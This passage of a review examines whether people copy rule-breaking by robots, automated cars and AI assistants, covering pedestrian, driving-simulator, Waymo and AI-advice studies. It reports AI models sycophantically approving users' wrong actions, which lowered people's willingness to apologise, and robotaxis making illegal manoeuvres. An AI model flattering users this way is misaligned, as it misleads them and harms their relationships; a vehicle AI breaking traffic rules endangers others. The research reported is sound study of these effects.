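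Other behaviour suggests that followers are looking for information about traffic. Pelé and colleagues report that some people follow another pedestrian off the kerb, decide that crossing is too dangerous and go back. These people must have relied on the other pedestrian's judgment when they set off. Followers also took longer to start on red than on green, possibly because seeing someone else cross prompted them to check the road themselves.

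Faria suggested that people feel safer making a dangerous crossing with others. Colley and colleagues cite several studies in which pedestrians in groups were more careless and accepted shorter gaps between vehicles. Jay and colleagues caution that researchers still need evidence that groups are safer because drivers see them more easily. Pedestrians may act on the belief that groups are safer even if it is false.

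### If a robot crosses first

These explanations make different predictions about a delivery robot that crosses on red.

| Why people follow | Would they follow a robot? | Where would they follow most? | What would remain after the robot had gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They think the norm has changed | Only if they count it as a pedestrian or assume that someone authorised it to cross | Where onlookers are unsure whether others accept crossing on red | More crossing on red, perhaps at other junctions too |
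| They think the road is clear | Yes, perhaps more than they would follow a person, if they trust its sensors | Where a parked lorry or a bend hides the traffic | Little, except more or less trust in robots |
| They want safety in numbers | Only if they expect drivers to notice it and brake | On busy roads, beside a large or brightly lit robot | Little, because the protection goes with the robot |

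The danger to followers also depends on why they follow. Someone who takes the robot as a sign that the road is clear may need longer to cross than it does, like the woman hit by the van in the earlier example. The designer could largely solve that problem by making the robot wait for a gap long enough for the slowest person at the kerb. Someone looking for safety in numbers is in danger if the robot leaves her behind in the road, so it would also have to slow down.

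Neither change would help if someone has decided that the rule no longer matters. The next day, she may cross on red at a junction where there is no robot and the gap in traffic is too short.

A robot's effect on what people believe others do would also depend on how many people already break the rule. Suppose 100 people and ten robots reach a crossing on red one morning, and all the robots cross. If onlookers count the robots as pedestrians, the share they see crossing on red rises from about 6 to 14 per cent in Nagoya, but only from 76 to 78 per cent in Strasbourg. The robots might still have little effect on behaviour in either city, because people in Nagoya are less inclined to follow a rule-breaker and the apparent norm in Strasbourg would barely change.

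Researchers could begin to separate the explanations by sending a robot across a road that everyone at the kerb can see is empty. Pedestrians wouldn't need the robot to show them that the road was clear or to protect them from traffic, so if they followed it, the most likely reason would be that their view of the norm had changed. Researchers could then block the pedestrians' view with a parked lorry to test how much more likely people are to follow a robot that seems to know the road is clear.

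The leader in all these pedestrian studies was a person, so applying the results to robots is an inference. It is most plausible when people follow a leader for information about traffic, since adults in the card game followed robots when they were unsure of the answer. It is least certain when people follow because they think the norm has changed.

### Virtual pedestrians and automated cars

Two virtual-reality experiments include machines, but as traffic rather than as the example people might follow. In the first, *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022), 36 people delivered pizzas across a busy virtual street. Cars passed in two waves about three seconds apart, and participants could step out in front of the second wave or wait until it had passed. The first car in that wave was either automated and always stopped for them, or driven by a human who might not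 stop.

When participants were alone, they had an estimated 38 per cent chance of crossing early. A virtual pedestrian who walked out in front of the second wave raised the chance by 33 percentage points, while a virtual police officer lowered it by 20. A virtual mother and child who waited made no difference overall.

The walker's effect is weaker evidence of imitation than it looks, because he also stopped the traffic. Anyone who followed him was crossing a road that he had just made safe. Şahin and colleagues point out that this turned a decision to break a rule into a decision to "free-ride". They also say that crossing early was not illegal in the game, which had no traffic lights, although the officer sometimes stopped people and took away their points.

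The walker raised the chance that participants would cross by 26 percentage points in front of automated cars and 37 points in front of human drivers. If people followed him only because he stopped the traffic, his effect should have been smaller with automated cars, which participants knew would stop for them anyway. The difference was in that direction but was not statistically significant, so it remains hard to tell whether people followed him because he made crossing safer or because he changed the norm.

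Colley and colleagues ran the second experiment with 18 people. In some trials, two virtual men and a woman stepped into the road immediately, even when a light strip on the first automated car signalled that it would not stop. Participants spent an average of 9.2 seconds on the pavement when this group crossed and 14.6 seconds when there was no group. The light strip did not detectably change the group's influence.

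Here too, vehicles in the far lane stopped once the group was in the road, so following it may have been a sensible response to the traffic. Colley and colleagues argue that the group's movement mattered and not just its presence, but they base this on a comparison with their earlier experiment, in which a group that stood still had no effect on crossing time. Şahin and colleagues also cite a simulator study in which a crossing group did not significantly affect participants' decisions.

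Both experiments also show that machines can encourage crossing without setting an example. Participants in the pizza game crossed early much more often in front of automated cars (an estimated 73 per cent chance) than in front of human drivers (26 per cent). When Şahin and colleagues compared only cases with an equal risk of a crash, the difference disappeared. People were taking advantage of the car's caution, and would do the same with a cautious driver.

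In another part of Colley's experiment, participants faced a stream of automated cars that signalled they would not yield, but braked if someone stepped in front of them. In each of the 54 runs, at least one car had to make an emergency stop. By their third run, participants were leaving the pavement after about 18 seconds instead of 25. Practice in the simulator may explain some of this, and eleven of the 18 participants said they would wait in real life. But the cars had broken no rule, so participants were not copying them. If jaywalking increased in a city after driverless cars arrived, people would not necessarily have learned it from the cars' own rolling stops.

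### Students who cheat beside a robot

Cheating is a useful comparison because it breaks a rule but involves no traffic, so people can't be copying others for safety. In *If you Cheat, I Cheat* (Ayub, Hu and colleagues, 2021), 78 students at Pennsylvania State University took turns sorting cards with a robot called Baxter. The students believed they would earn extra course credit if they and Baxter each sorted ten cards correctly within seven minutes. A researcher secretly controlled Baxter and made it sort only eight or nine, some of them wrongly, so a student who wanted the credit had to consider cheating.

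Each student first watched an accomplice, posing as another participant, do the task. In half of the conditions, the accomplice followed the rules. In the others, he sighed with frustration, peeked at the next card, went ahead without waiting for Baxter and sorted cards on its behalf. Either way, the researcher then congratulated him on earning the credit.

Of the 41 students who saw the accomplice cheat, 36 (88 per cent) cheated too, compared with 7 of the 37 (19 per cent) who saw him play fairly. Leaving a written list of the rules on the table had no reliable effect. Among students who saw him cheat, 80 per cent of those with the list and 95 per cent of those without it cheated.

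Only 22 of the 36 students seen cheating on the videos said afterwards that they had cheated. Some of the others may have been embarrassed, but some may have concluded from watching the accomplice that this was an acceptable way to play. Students also used two tricks that he had not shown them, including sorting the same card again, so they had learned more than his technique.

The accomplice may have changed students' beliefs about whether cheating was necessary, as well as whether it was acceptable. Students who saw him cheat heard that cheating had earned the credit, while those who saw him play fairly heard that fair play had earned it, even though Baxter had fallen short. The second group may therefore have expected to succeed without cheating, which would make the gap between the groups larger than a change in norms alone would.

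The students were copying a person. Baxter, their slow partner, never cheated, so the experiment doesn't show that people imitate a cheating robot. It also doesn't show that people cheat more readily beside a robot than beside a person, because nobody did the task with a human partner. To test whether people imitate the robot, researchers would have to make Baxter peek at the cards.

### A robot's presence and a robot's example

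Other experiments test whether people cheat less when a robot is in the room. Petisca, Esteves and Paiva (2019), in *Cheating with robots*, had 72 people throw a virtual die 20 times. Before each throw, participants silently guessed whether the higher number would be on the top or the bottom. They reported their guess after seeing the result, so they could lie without anyone knowing. They scored the number on their chosen side, and 75 points earned them five euros.

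Twenty-one people played alone. Another 26 had a robot head beside them that followed them with its gaze but said nothing. The other 25 had a robot that faced them, explained the task, told them when ten throws remained and announced their score. Honest guesses should be right half the time on average.

| Condition | Average share of guesses reported as correct | Reliably above 50 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
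| Alone | 59% | Yes |
| Silent, watching robot | 53% | No |
| Talking, watching robot | 58% | Yes |

Petisca and colleagues conclude that the silent robot inhibited cheating and the talking one did not. The evidence is weak, because cheating did not differ significantly among the three groups. Differences at least this large would occur more than a third of the time if neither robot had any effect. Participants also felt about equally watched by both robots, so feeling watched would not easily explain why only one of them would inhibit cheating.

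The task made small amounts of cheating hard to detect. The top and bottom of a die always add up to seven, so an honest player averages 3.5 points a throw, or 70 in total. A player with average luck could reach 75 by lying once to turn one point into six. That lie would raise the player's share of correct guesses by only five percentage points, and the largest difference between the groups was six.

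Earlier findings also conflict. Petisca and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which people cheated more when alone than when a researcher or a robot with randomly moving eyes was present. They also describe a field study in which people stole more snacks from a table watched by a robot, or by nobody, than from one watched by a person. These people may have thought the robot could not judge or catch them. Ayub and colleagues summarise Petisca's die experiment together with a later one, and report that people cheated as much with the robot as alone.

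The robot did not cheat in any of these studies, so they measure the effect of its presence rather than imitation of its behavior. That effect depends on whether people think the robot can record them, report them or think badly of them.

Repeating Lefkowitz and colleagues' 1955 crossing experiment with a robot in place of the man would separate the effect of the robot's presence from the effect of imitation. Researchers would compare how many people cross on red when there is no robot, when a robot waits and when it crosses. Comparing no robot with a waiting robot would show the effect of its presence, although a waiting robot may also set a good example, and comparing a waiting robot with a crossing one would show the effect of its conduct. Without the waiting condition, researchers could miss both effects because they could cancel out. For example, if the robot's camera made ten people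 in a hundred wait and its crossing led ten others to follow, comparing a crossing robot with no robot would show no change.

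## Whether drivers copy automated cars

In the pedestrian studies, a human always set the example. Research on drivers is more relevant because it measures how people's driving changes around automated vehicles, either on the road or in a simulator. Road-safety researchers call this behavioural adaptation, a change in how people act, often without noticing, after a technology enters their surroundings. Most of the studies measure how closely people follow the vehicle ahead, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether drivers would copy an automated car that rolls through a stop line.

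### Why a gap can be safe for a machine and unsafe for a person

Researchers usually measure following distance as time headway, the number of seconds between the vehicle ahead passing a point and the following vehicle reaching it. At 100 km/h, a headway of 1.4 seconds is about 39 metres and one of 0.3 seconds is about 8 metres. *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (Louw, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual range for human drivers as 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

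Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed and the one in front brakes hard. If the car behind brakes equally hard, it needs the same distance to stop, plus the distance it covers before its brakes come on. Ignoring the length of the cars, it avoids a collision only if its headway is longer than its reaction time.

Electronically linked automated vehicles can travel in a tight line, or platoon. In *Social contagion when driving among automated vehicles* (De Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij, 2022), simulated automated vehicles had a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and simulated human drivers 0.8 seconds. At a headway of 0.3 seconds, the automated vehicle has 0.2 seconds to spare. Even an attentive human driver at the same distance would brake half a second too late. If both vehicles braked from 100 km/h as hard as an ordinary car can, she would hit the one in front while going about 20 km/h faster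 than it. A driver who copies the spacing she sees in a platoon lacks the reaction time that makes it safe.

### Driving beside a platoon

Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues (2014), in *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, tested whether drivers copy such short gaps. Thirty people followed a vehicle along a simulated motorway. In one condition the platoons near them kept headways of 0.3 seconds, in another 1.4 seconds, and in a third there were no platoons. People's average and minimum headways were significantly shorter beside the 0.3-second platoons than beside the 1.4-second ones. They also spent more time at headways under one second, which the researchers regard as unsafe.

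The platoons were in the next lane, so their spacing did not make it any safer to follow the vehicle ahead. Imitation is therefore a more convincing explanation here than it was for the virtual pedestrian, who stopped the traffic for anyone behind him. But the effect did not carry over from one platoon condition to the other, which the researchers took as a sign that it doesn't last.

An earlier experiment suggests a limit to how closely people will copy automated cars. Gouy, Diels and colleagues (2013), in *Do drivers reduce their headway to a lead vehicle*, measured the headways that 42 drivers kept and the range of headways at which they felt safe. Driving beside platoons with 0.3-second gaps led people to follow more closely, and their shortest headways came very close to the minimum they felt safe with but did not fall below it. That minimum stayed much the same throughout.

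How noticeable the platoons are also seems to affect how people drive. In *The impact of a dedicated lane for connected and automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues, 2021), 51 people drove on a simulated three-lane motorway where 43 per cent of vehicles were automated and travelled in platoons of two or three. People drove much as they did in ordinary traffic when the platoons were scattered across all the lanes, but they followed more closely when the platoons had their own lane, especially in the lane beside it. With the dedicated lane, they also accepted gaps up to 12.7 per cent shorter when merging from a slip road.

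The researchers conclude that drivers imitate platoons once a dedicated lane makes the platoons conspicuous. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) summarises a related Dutch experiment by Schoenmakers and others, which found that people kept shorter headways beside an open automated lane than beside one behind a guardrail. Perhaps the guardrail made the platoon look more like a tram than like fellow drivers. Today's robotaxis are mostly scattered among other cars, which resembles the condition in which Razmi Rad's drivers did not change their behaviour.

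As part of LEVITATE, a European project on the effects of automated transport, De Zwart and colleagues instead had people drive the same route with none, half or all of the surrounding vehicles automated. The automated vehicles stayed 0.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, while the simulated human drivers stayed 1.1 seconds behind. Participants followed more closely as the share of automated vehicles rose. They also drove at a steadier speed, which may have made the shorter gaps somewhat less dangerous.

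People also set off sooner at green lights and accelerated harder when the vehicles in the next lane were automated. They may have been imitating those vehicles, which moved off 0.1 seconds after the light changed, or using them as a signal that it had changed.

The researchers randomised the vehicles' colours so that participants could not identify the automated ones by colour. Participants were probably responding to how the traffic moved, regardless of what was driving it. If so, a fleet could influence people who never notice that its cars are driverless. But the sample was small, because simulator sickness stopped 15 of the 32 recruits from finishing.

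### After the car hands back control

Louw and colleagues studied 28 drivers who rode in the automated car themselves, in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each driver first followed a car manually along an urban road with a 40 mph limit. The automated system then took over for about five minutes at a time, followed another car at a headway of 0.5 or 1.5 seconds, and handed back control. Every driver experienced both headways.

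Drivers kept an average headway of 3.78 seconds before using the automation and 2.7 seconds afterwards. This drop probably overstates the automation's influence. Every driver began with a manual drive, when they were least used to the simulator, and Louw and colleagues note that headways in that drive were longer than those usually seen on real roads.

The comparison between the two automated headways is more reliable, because the researchers varied which one came first. Drivers shortened their own headway by 1.25 seconds after the system had kept a 0.5-second gap and by 0.9 seconds after it had kept a 1.5-second gap. The difference, about a third of a second, was only just statistically significant. Even after the shorter gap, drivers stayed about 2.5 seconds behind the car ahead, five times the system's gap.

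They did so even though 84 per cent disagreed, after the 0.5-second drives, that the system had kept a safe distance. Drivers were divided over whether the automation had changed how they drove, and their answers did not match what the simulator recorded. A company that relied on a customer survey could therefore miss the effect.

While the system drove, half the drivers were free to watch the road and the other half played a game on a touch screen. Afterwards, both groups shortened their headways by about the same amount. The players may have glanced up often enough to notice the gap, and everyone saw the road just after the system asked them to take over. Even so, drivers didn't need to watch the system closely for its behaviour to affect theirs.

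Participants in the experiment used the automation for a few short drives at most. Research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, gives conflicting hints about the effects of longer use. Louw and colleagues cite one study in which drivers followed more closely after using it, another in which experienced users left longer gaps, and a third that found no change.

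### When the surrounding gaps don't explain the change

*Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* (Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi, 2022) reports that drivers left longer gaps among cautious automated cars in one setting but not in another. They would leave longer gaps if they copied the spacing around them, because the researchers had programmed the automated cars to do so. In the study, 18 people drove in a moving simulator on a three-lane motorway, with all the other cars either human-driven or automated. Participants knew which was which because the human-driven cars were black and the automated ones red.

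| Starting point | Surrounding cars | Average gap between surrounding cars | Average gap participants kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | Human-driven | 2.6 s | 3.0 s |
| Main road | Automated | 2.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Slip road | Human-driven | 2.9 s | 2.3 s |
| Slip road | Automated | 3.3 s | 1.3 s |

On the main road, participants kept longer gaps among the cautious automated cars, as imitation would predict. But when they joined from the slip road, they followed a second closer. Aramrattana and colleagues suspect this was because the automated cars drove slowly and bunched in the lane that participants had to enter, so they had to squeeze in. These results are averages, and some people lengthened their gaps in the same situation in which others shortened them. The drives lasted only one to three minutes, so some participants may still have been getting used to the task.

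Average headway can change even when no driver changes her habits. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 people drive in a simulator among different numbers of automated trucks. When trucks rose from 20 to 80 per cent of the vehicles the simulator generated, people spent 18.1 per cent of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle, down from 28.5 per cent.

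People kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars throughout, and with more trucks on the road they spent 48 per cent of their time behind one instead of 8 per cent. Their distance behind each type of vehicle did not detectably change, so the trucks do not seem to have taught them caution. Chen and colleagues contrast this with Gouy's finding and suggest that the difference may be because the trucks in their own study kept fairly long gaps and drove in short platoons. They also averaged over whole drives, which could hide a brief effect right after passing a platoon.

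### Taking advantage of a cautious car

Soni and colleagues ran a field test whose design rules out imitation of driving style. On a quiet Dutch road, 18 people in their own cars met a test car that the same professional drove the same way every time. For some runs, the researchers added a fake roof sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the wheel low, where his hands were hard to see.

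Participants signalled by hand the last moment they would pull out in front of the approaching car. They accepted smaller gaps when they thought it was driving itself, although nobody pulled out at that point. They also left less room after overtaking it. The car drove the same way either way, so they could not have learned this from its driving. Soni and colleagues suggest that people were exploiting the technology, and those who had heard good things about the car interacted with it more closely.

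Drivers seem to treat real robotaxis in a similar way. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings made by cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. It compares 706 occasions when a human driver cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 when one cut in front of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymos and 9.57 metres in front of the other cars. The difference was similar when the researchers compared only cases with similar speeds.

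The most extreme cut-ins, those at less than five metres, were rarer in front of Waymos (9 per cent compared with 14 per cent). Alhuraish and colleagues think drivers either exploit the cars' caution or trust their smooth braking. Neither is imitation, because drivers who cut in are not copying anything the Waymo did. Pedestrians in the virtual pizza game similarly took advantage of automated cars.

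Several road studies have also found that people follow automated cars more closely than they follow human drivers. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, used recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft's automated cars to test three other explanations:

- The two sets of recordings may capture different traffic situations, for example more steady cruising in one and more braking in the other.
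- Automated cars may vary their driving less, which makes them easier to follow at a short distance.
- Automated cars may drive differently in other respects, which changes the gap behind them even if the follower's habits stay the same.

All three contributed to the shorter headways. A short gap behind an automated car is therefore poor evidence that drivers have adapted to such cars, though the finding doesn't rule out that some do. It is even weaker evidence of copying, because the automated car may itself be leaving a long gap.

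The best evidence for imitation comes from simulators in which people followed an ordinary vehicle beside a closely spaced platoon. Those drivers gradually followed more closely, with no clear moment at which to decide whether to break a rule. A driver at a stop line does have such a moment, because she knows she is supposed to stop. But she can also slow to walking pace instead, hardly notice the difference, and go a little faster next time. If imitation affects how drivers behave at stop lines, it may work more through this gradual drift than through a decision that the rule no longer applies.

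### What Waymo changed in 2025

Waymo's cars used to have a reputation for extreme caution. Bindley (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the cars had begun to change lanes more readily, start faster and push past other traffic. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

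Some independent evidence supports that reasoning. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) compared Waymo and Lyft vehicles at junctions without traffic lights and concluded that Lyft's more conservative cars often provoked aggressive responses from human drivers. A more assertive car may give the people around it fewer reasons to drive badly, even if it sets a worse example.

The reported deviations vary a great deal in how well anyone has established them, and in whether Waymo intended them.

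| Reported behaviour | Who reported it | Waymo's position |
|---|---|---|
| An illegal U-turn in San Bruno in September 2025 | Two police officers who saw it | The remote operator apologised and said the company would look into it |
| Changing lanes without signalling in San Francisco | Bindley | No comment on specific incidents |
| Slowing at an intersection without fully stopping | A resident who had heard about it from a friend | The cars are designed to come to a full stop |
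| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck | Waymo | Intended, because the car should also avoid obstructing traffic |

The evidence is weakest for the rolling stop, and if it happened, it went against Waymo's stated design. The driverless fleet that rolls through thousands of stop lines a day is still hypothetical. Crossing the double yellow line is the clearest case of a deliberate deviation, and Waymo defends it by saying that a human driver would do the same.

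In that case the machine is imitating people, so people could learn less from it. The San Francisco resident who passed on the story about the rolling stop told Bindley that she does them herself when it is safe. Seeing a Waymo do one would teach her little, though it might reassure her that the habit is normal.

Making automated cars less strict can also remove a good influence that doesn't depend on imitation. When a Waymo stops fully at a stop sign, the driver behind it has to stop too, whatever she thinks of the rule. If the Waymo rolls through, she can follow it at walking pace.

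### Notices instead of tickets

The officers in San Bruno pulled the Waymo over but could not ticket it, because California law did not let them cite a car without a driver. That changed on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees an alleged traffic violation may now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles memo *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

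FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* describes the notices as mirroring the consequences human drivers face. That overstates the similarity, because a notice carries no fine, according to the website Wheelfront. The manufacturer must report the details to the department within 72 hours, or 24 hours for a serious violation, and the department can suspend or revoke the manufacturer's permit for repeated or egregious violations. Losing a permit would hurt a company far more than a traffic fine, but a single illegal U-turn is unlikely to lead to that.

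The notices could affect imitation by changing what drivers think the authorities approve of. Under the old law, someone who knew that police couldn't ticket a Waymo might have seen it as a special case, like an ambulance, and found no reason to copy it, or she might have concluded that nobody minded what it did. The new law makes clear that the ordinary rules apply to driverless cars, but an onlooker learns this only if she sees the police stop one or hears about the notice. If a notice reaches only the company and the department, it may lead to better software while the driver who saw the U-turn never learns that it was wrong.

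### What a driver who copies a Waymo would lack

Waymo's driverless cars have a better safety record than human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published in July by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, compared the two groups' crashes per mile in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

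Companies must report minor scrapes that most people would never mention, so the researchers had to judge which crashes to compare. Of 736 crashes from several companies, they considered only 22 per cent serious enough for a reasonable person to report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places had about three times that rate.

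Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample was small.

David Harkey, the institute's president, attributes the difference partly to human drivers who are impaired, drowsy or distracted. A driver who copies a Waymo's quick start or tight lane change lacks the car's sensors and may also be less attentive.

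However, the threefold difference is an average over all driving, so it does not measure how much riskier a particular manoeuvre is for a person. A careful driver may roll through an open junction almost as safely as the car, but at the junction with the hedge her risk could be far more than three times the car's.

The crash data also end in 2024, before the changes that Bindley described. They show that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers when the cars drove more cautiously, but not how much of that advantage remains now that they drive more assertively. If the cars have lost some of it, their new style is less safe for them as well as for anyone who copies it.

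### The missing road study

No road study appears to show human drivers copying a robotaxi's rule-breaking. The road research on Waymo and Lyft measures how closely people follow automated cars or cut in front of them, and Soni's test car broke no rules. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that there are no large-scale data tracking people's interactions with automated vehicles over time as the share of such vehicles changes.

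Researchers could start by using cameras at junctions with stop signs to compare how often drivers stop fully after seeing a robotaxi stop, a robotaxi roll through or a human driver roll through. They would have to exclude the driver directly behind, who must stop if the robotaxi does, and study drivers waiting on the other roads. They would also have to account for how quiet the junction is, because drivers are tempted to roll through a quiet one whether or not anyone has set an example.

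A software update would make a better test, because it can change a whole fleet's behaviour at once while the roads and most of the drivers stay the same. If Waymo changed how its cars treat double yellow lines in one city, researchers could compare human drivers there before and after the update with drivers in a city without the update. They could then check whether the same drivers also crossed the lines more often on roads that the robotaxis don't serve, which would be evidence that the habit carries over.

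## Whether AI advice changes what people do

Whether drivers copy a robotaxi's rule-breaking is hard to study on the road. Advice from an AI assistant is easier to study, because researchers can randomly assign who receives it and what it recommends. Experiments of this kind are the most direct evidence about cases like the assistant that tells a woman to praise a bad dinner.

However, the experiments measure different things. Some ask people what is right just after they talk to a model, some ask them weeks later what they did, and some record what they do. These measures can give different results. In the Leeds driving simulator, for example, people's opinions about whether automation had changed their driving did not match recordings of how they drove.

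### What people say is right

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from the model GPT-4o. One reasoned from fixed moral rules, and the other reasoned from whatever would produce the most well-being overall. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they judged each dilemma again after discussing it with one of the chatbots, and two weeks after that they judged them all again alone.

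Each dilemma describes a harmful act and asks whether it is appropriate. In ten of them the harm brings a large benefit, so rules and outcomes favour different answers. In the other ten a similar harm brings too little benefit to be worth it, so both favour rejecting it. A method called process dissociation turns the answers into two scores:

Outcome score = share of low-benefit harms rejected − share of high-benefit harms rejected

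Rule score = share of high-benefit harms rejected ÷ (1 − outcome score)

Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten low-benefit harms and six of the ten high-benefit ones. Her outcome score is 0.3, because the size of the benefit changed her answer in about three cases out of ten. Her rule score is 0.6 divided by 0.7, or about 0.86, because she rejected most of the harms in the other cases. The number of harms she accepted could not, alone, distinguish a person who weighs harm against benefit from one who doesn't mind harm.

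Each chatbot raised the score that matched its reasoning and left the other score about the same. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score. A gap of 0.98 means the average person who had talked to the outcome-based chatbot scored higher than about 84 per cent of those who had talked to the other one. Two weeks later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73.

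Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments instead of going along with the chatbot. That is plausible, since they had no one to please at the follow-up. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, and some may have remembered their answers.

A second study, with 274 Americans, gives some evidence that the influence reached beyond those dilemmas. After the discussions, participants rated 11 new policies that their local government might adopt, such as compulsory vaccination and legal prostitution, none of which the chatbots had mentioned. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's inclination to follow rules, and people with a stronger inclination were less willing to vote for any of the 11. The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable influence of this kind. These estimates assume that the chatbot changed people's moral inclinations and that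 those inclinations then changed their policy views, but the researchers randomised only the chatbot.

People also change their minds after seeing a model's arguments against their view. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan about two versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves five. Participants then saw ChatGPT's counterarguments to their answers. About 32 per cent reversed their judgment on pulling a switch and 37 per cent on pushing a man off a footbridge. Every participant saw a counterargument, so some might have changed their minds just from thinking about the question again. People who were less confident at first were more likely to switch, whereas general trust in AI made no detectable difference.

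An assistant that gives millions of users the same advice could move a community towards a particular norm. A model that always argues the other side doesn't necessarily do this, because it pushes people with opposing views in opposite directions.

The reasons a model gives seem to matter less than one might hope, as Krügel and colleagues' experiment already suggested. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett compared advice given with good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than no reasons, but absurd ones seemed to make it less persuasive. In another of their studies, the model's past performance made no difference either. People apparently judged each reply separately and followed it unless something was obviously wrong. If so, they would probably follow an assistant's advice to tell a white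 lie unless it sounded absurd.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with more than 76,000 people. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that the number of checkable factual claims a model made best predicted how persuasive it was. Models told to emphasise facts were 27 per cent more persuasive than models just told to persuade. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. The instructions and training that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

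Perhaps facts matter more in politics because people know less about a policy than about how to treat a friend. The two sets of studies also measure different things, since a chatbot can give clear moral advice without giving reasons, but it can hardly argue for a tax without saying anything about it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how long such persuasion lasts. In the study, AI models and people argued for positions on British policy in text chats lasting a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. On a 100-point scale, the debaters raised agreement 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models raised it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

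Five to ten months later, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their views again. The models' effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. So Lyu's two-week follow-up may be weak evidence of what happens over the following year, especially for someone who has a single conversation. People who consult an assistant every day might keep renewing the effect, but this experiment did not include daily use.

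### When the assistant takes the user's side

An assistant can also affect how people treat each other by approving of what they have already done. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users excessively. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these people were in the wrong, but the models approved of what they had done in 51 per cent of cases.

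Across all the material, the models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Maier and colleagues point out that Redditors may be unusually harsh judges. In their own experiment on charitable giving, an AI model and ordinary people gave advice in the same kind of live chat. The AI approved of the other person's plans in 87 per cent of chats and the human advisers in 47 per cent, so the gap does not depend on Reddit.

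Cheng's team tested how approval affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would think they were wrong, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of chat.

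| Experiment | How far "in the right" people felt | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who got the sycophantic replies with those who got the others. Repairing the relationship meant steps such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The label made no detectable difference to either result, so telling users they are talking to a machine probably wouldn't protect them.

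The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people know much more about their own quarrels than about invented ones. Willingness to repair the relationship fell by about half a point on the seven-point scale. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, also found that the sycophantic model's replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. Users may have felt less need to apologise because the conversation was mostly about them.

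Every group in the live experiment chatted with a model, so it is unclear whether the sycophantic model made people less willing to apologise or the other model made them more willing. A designer who wants to know whether existing assistants do harm needs to know which. The experiment also recorded intentions rather than behaviour, and someone who says she is unlikely to apologise may do so anyway when she next sees her sister.

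People trusted the sycophantic model more and were more eager to use it again. A company that trains its models on what users like could therefore make those models more sycophantic without intending to.

### What people say they did

The largest study of whether people act on personal advice from AI relies on self-reports. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in Britain for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of them said they had followed its advice.

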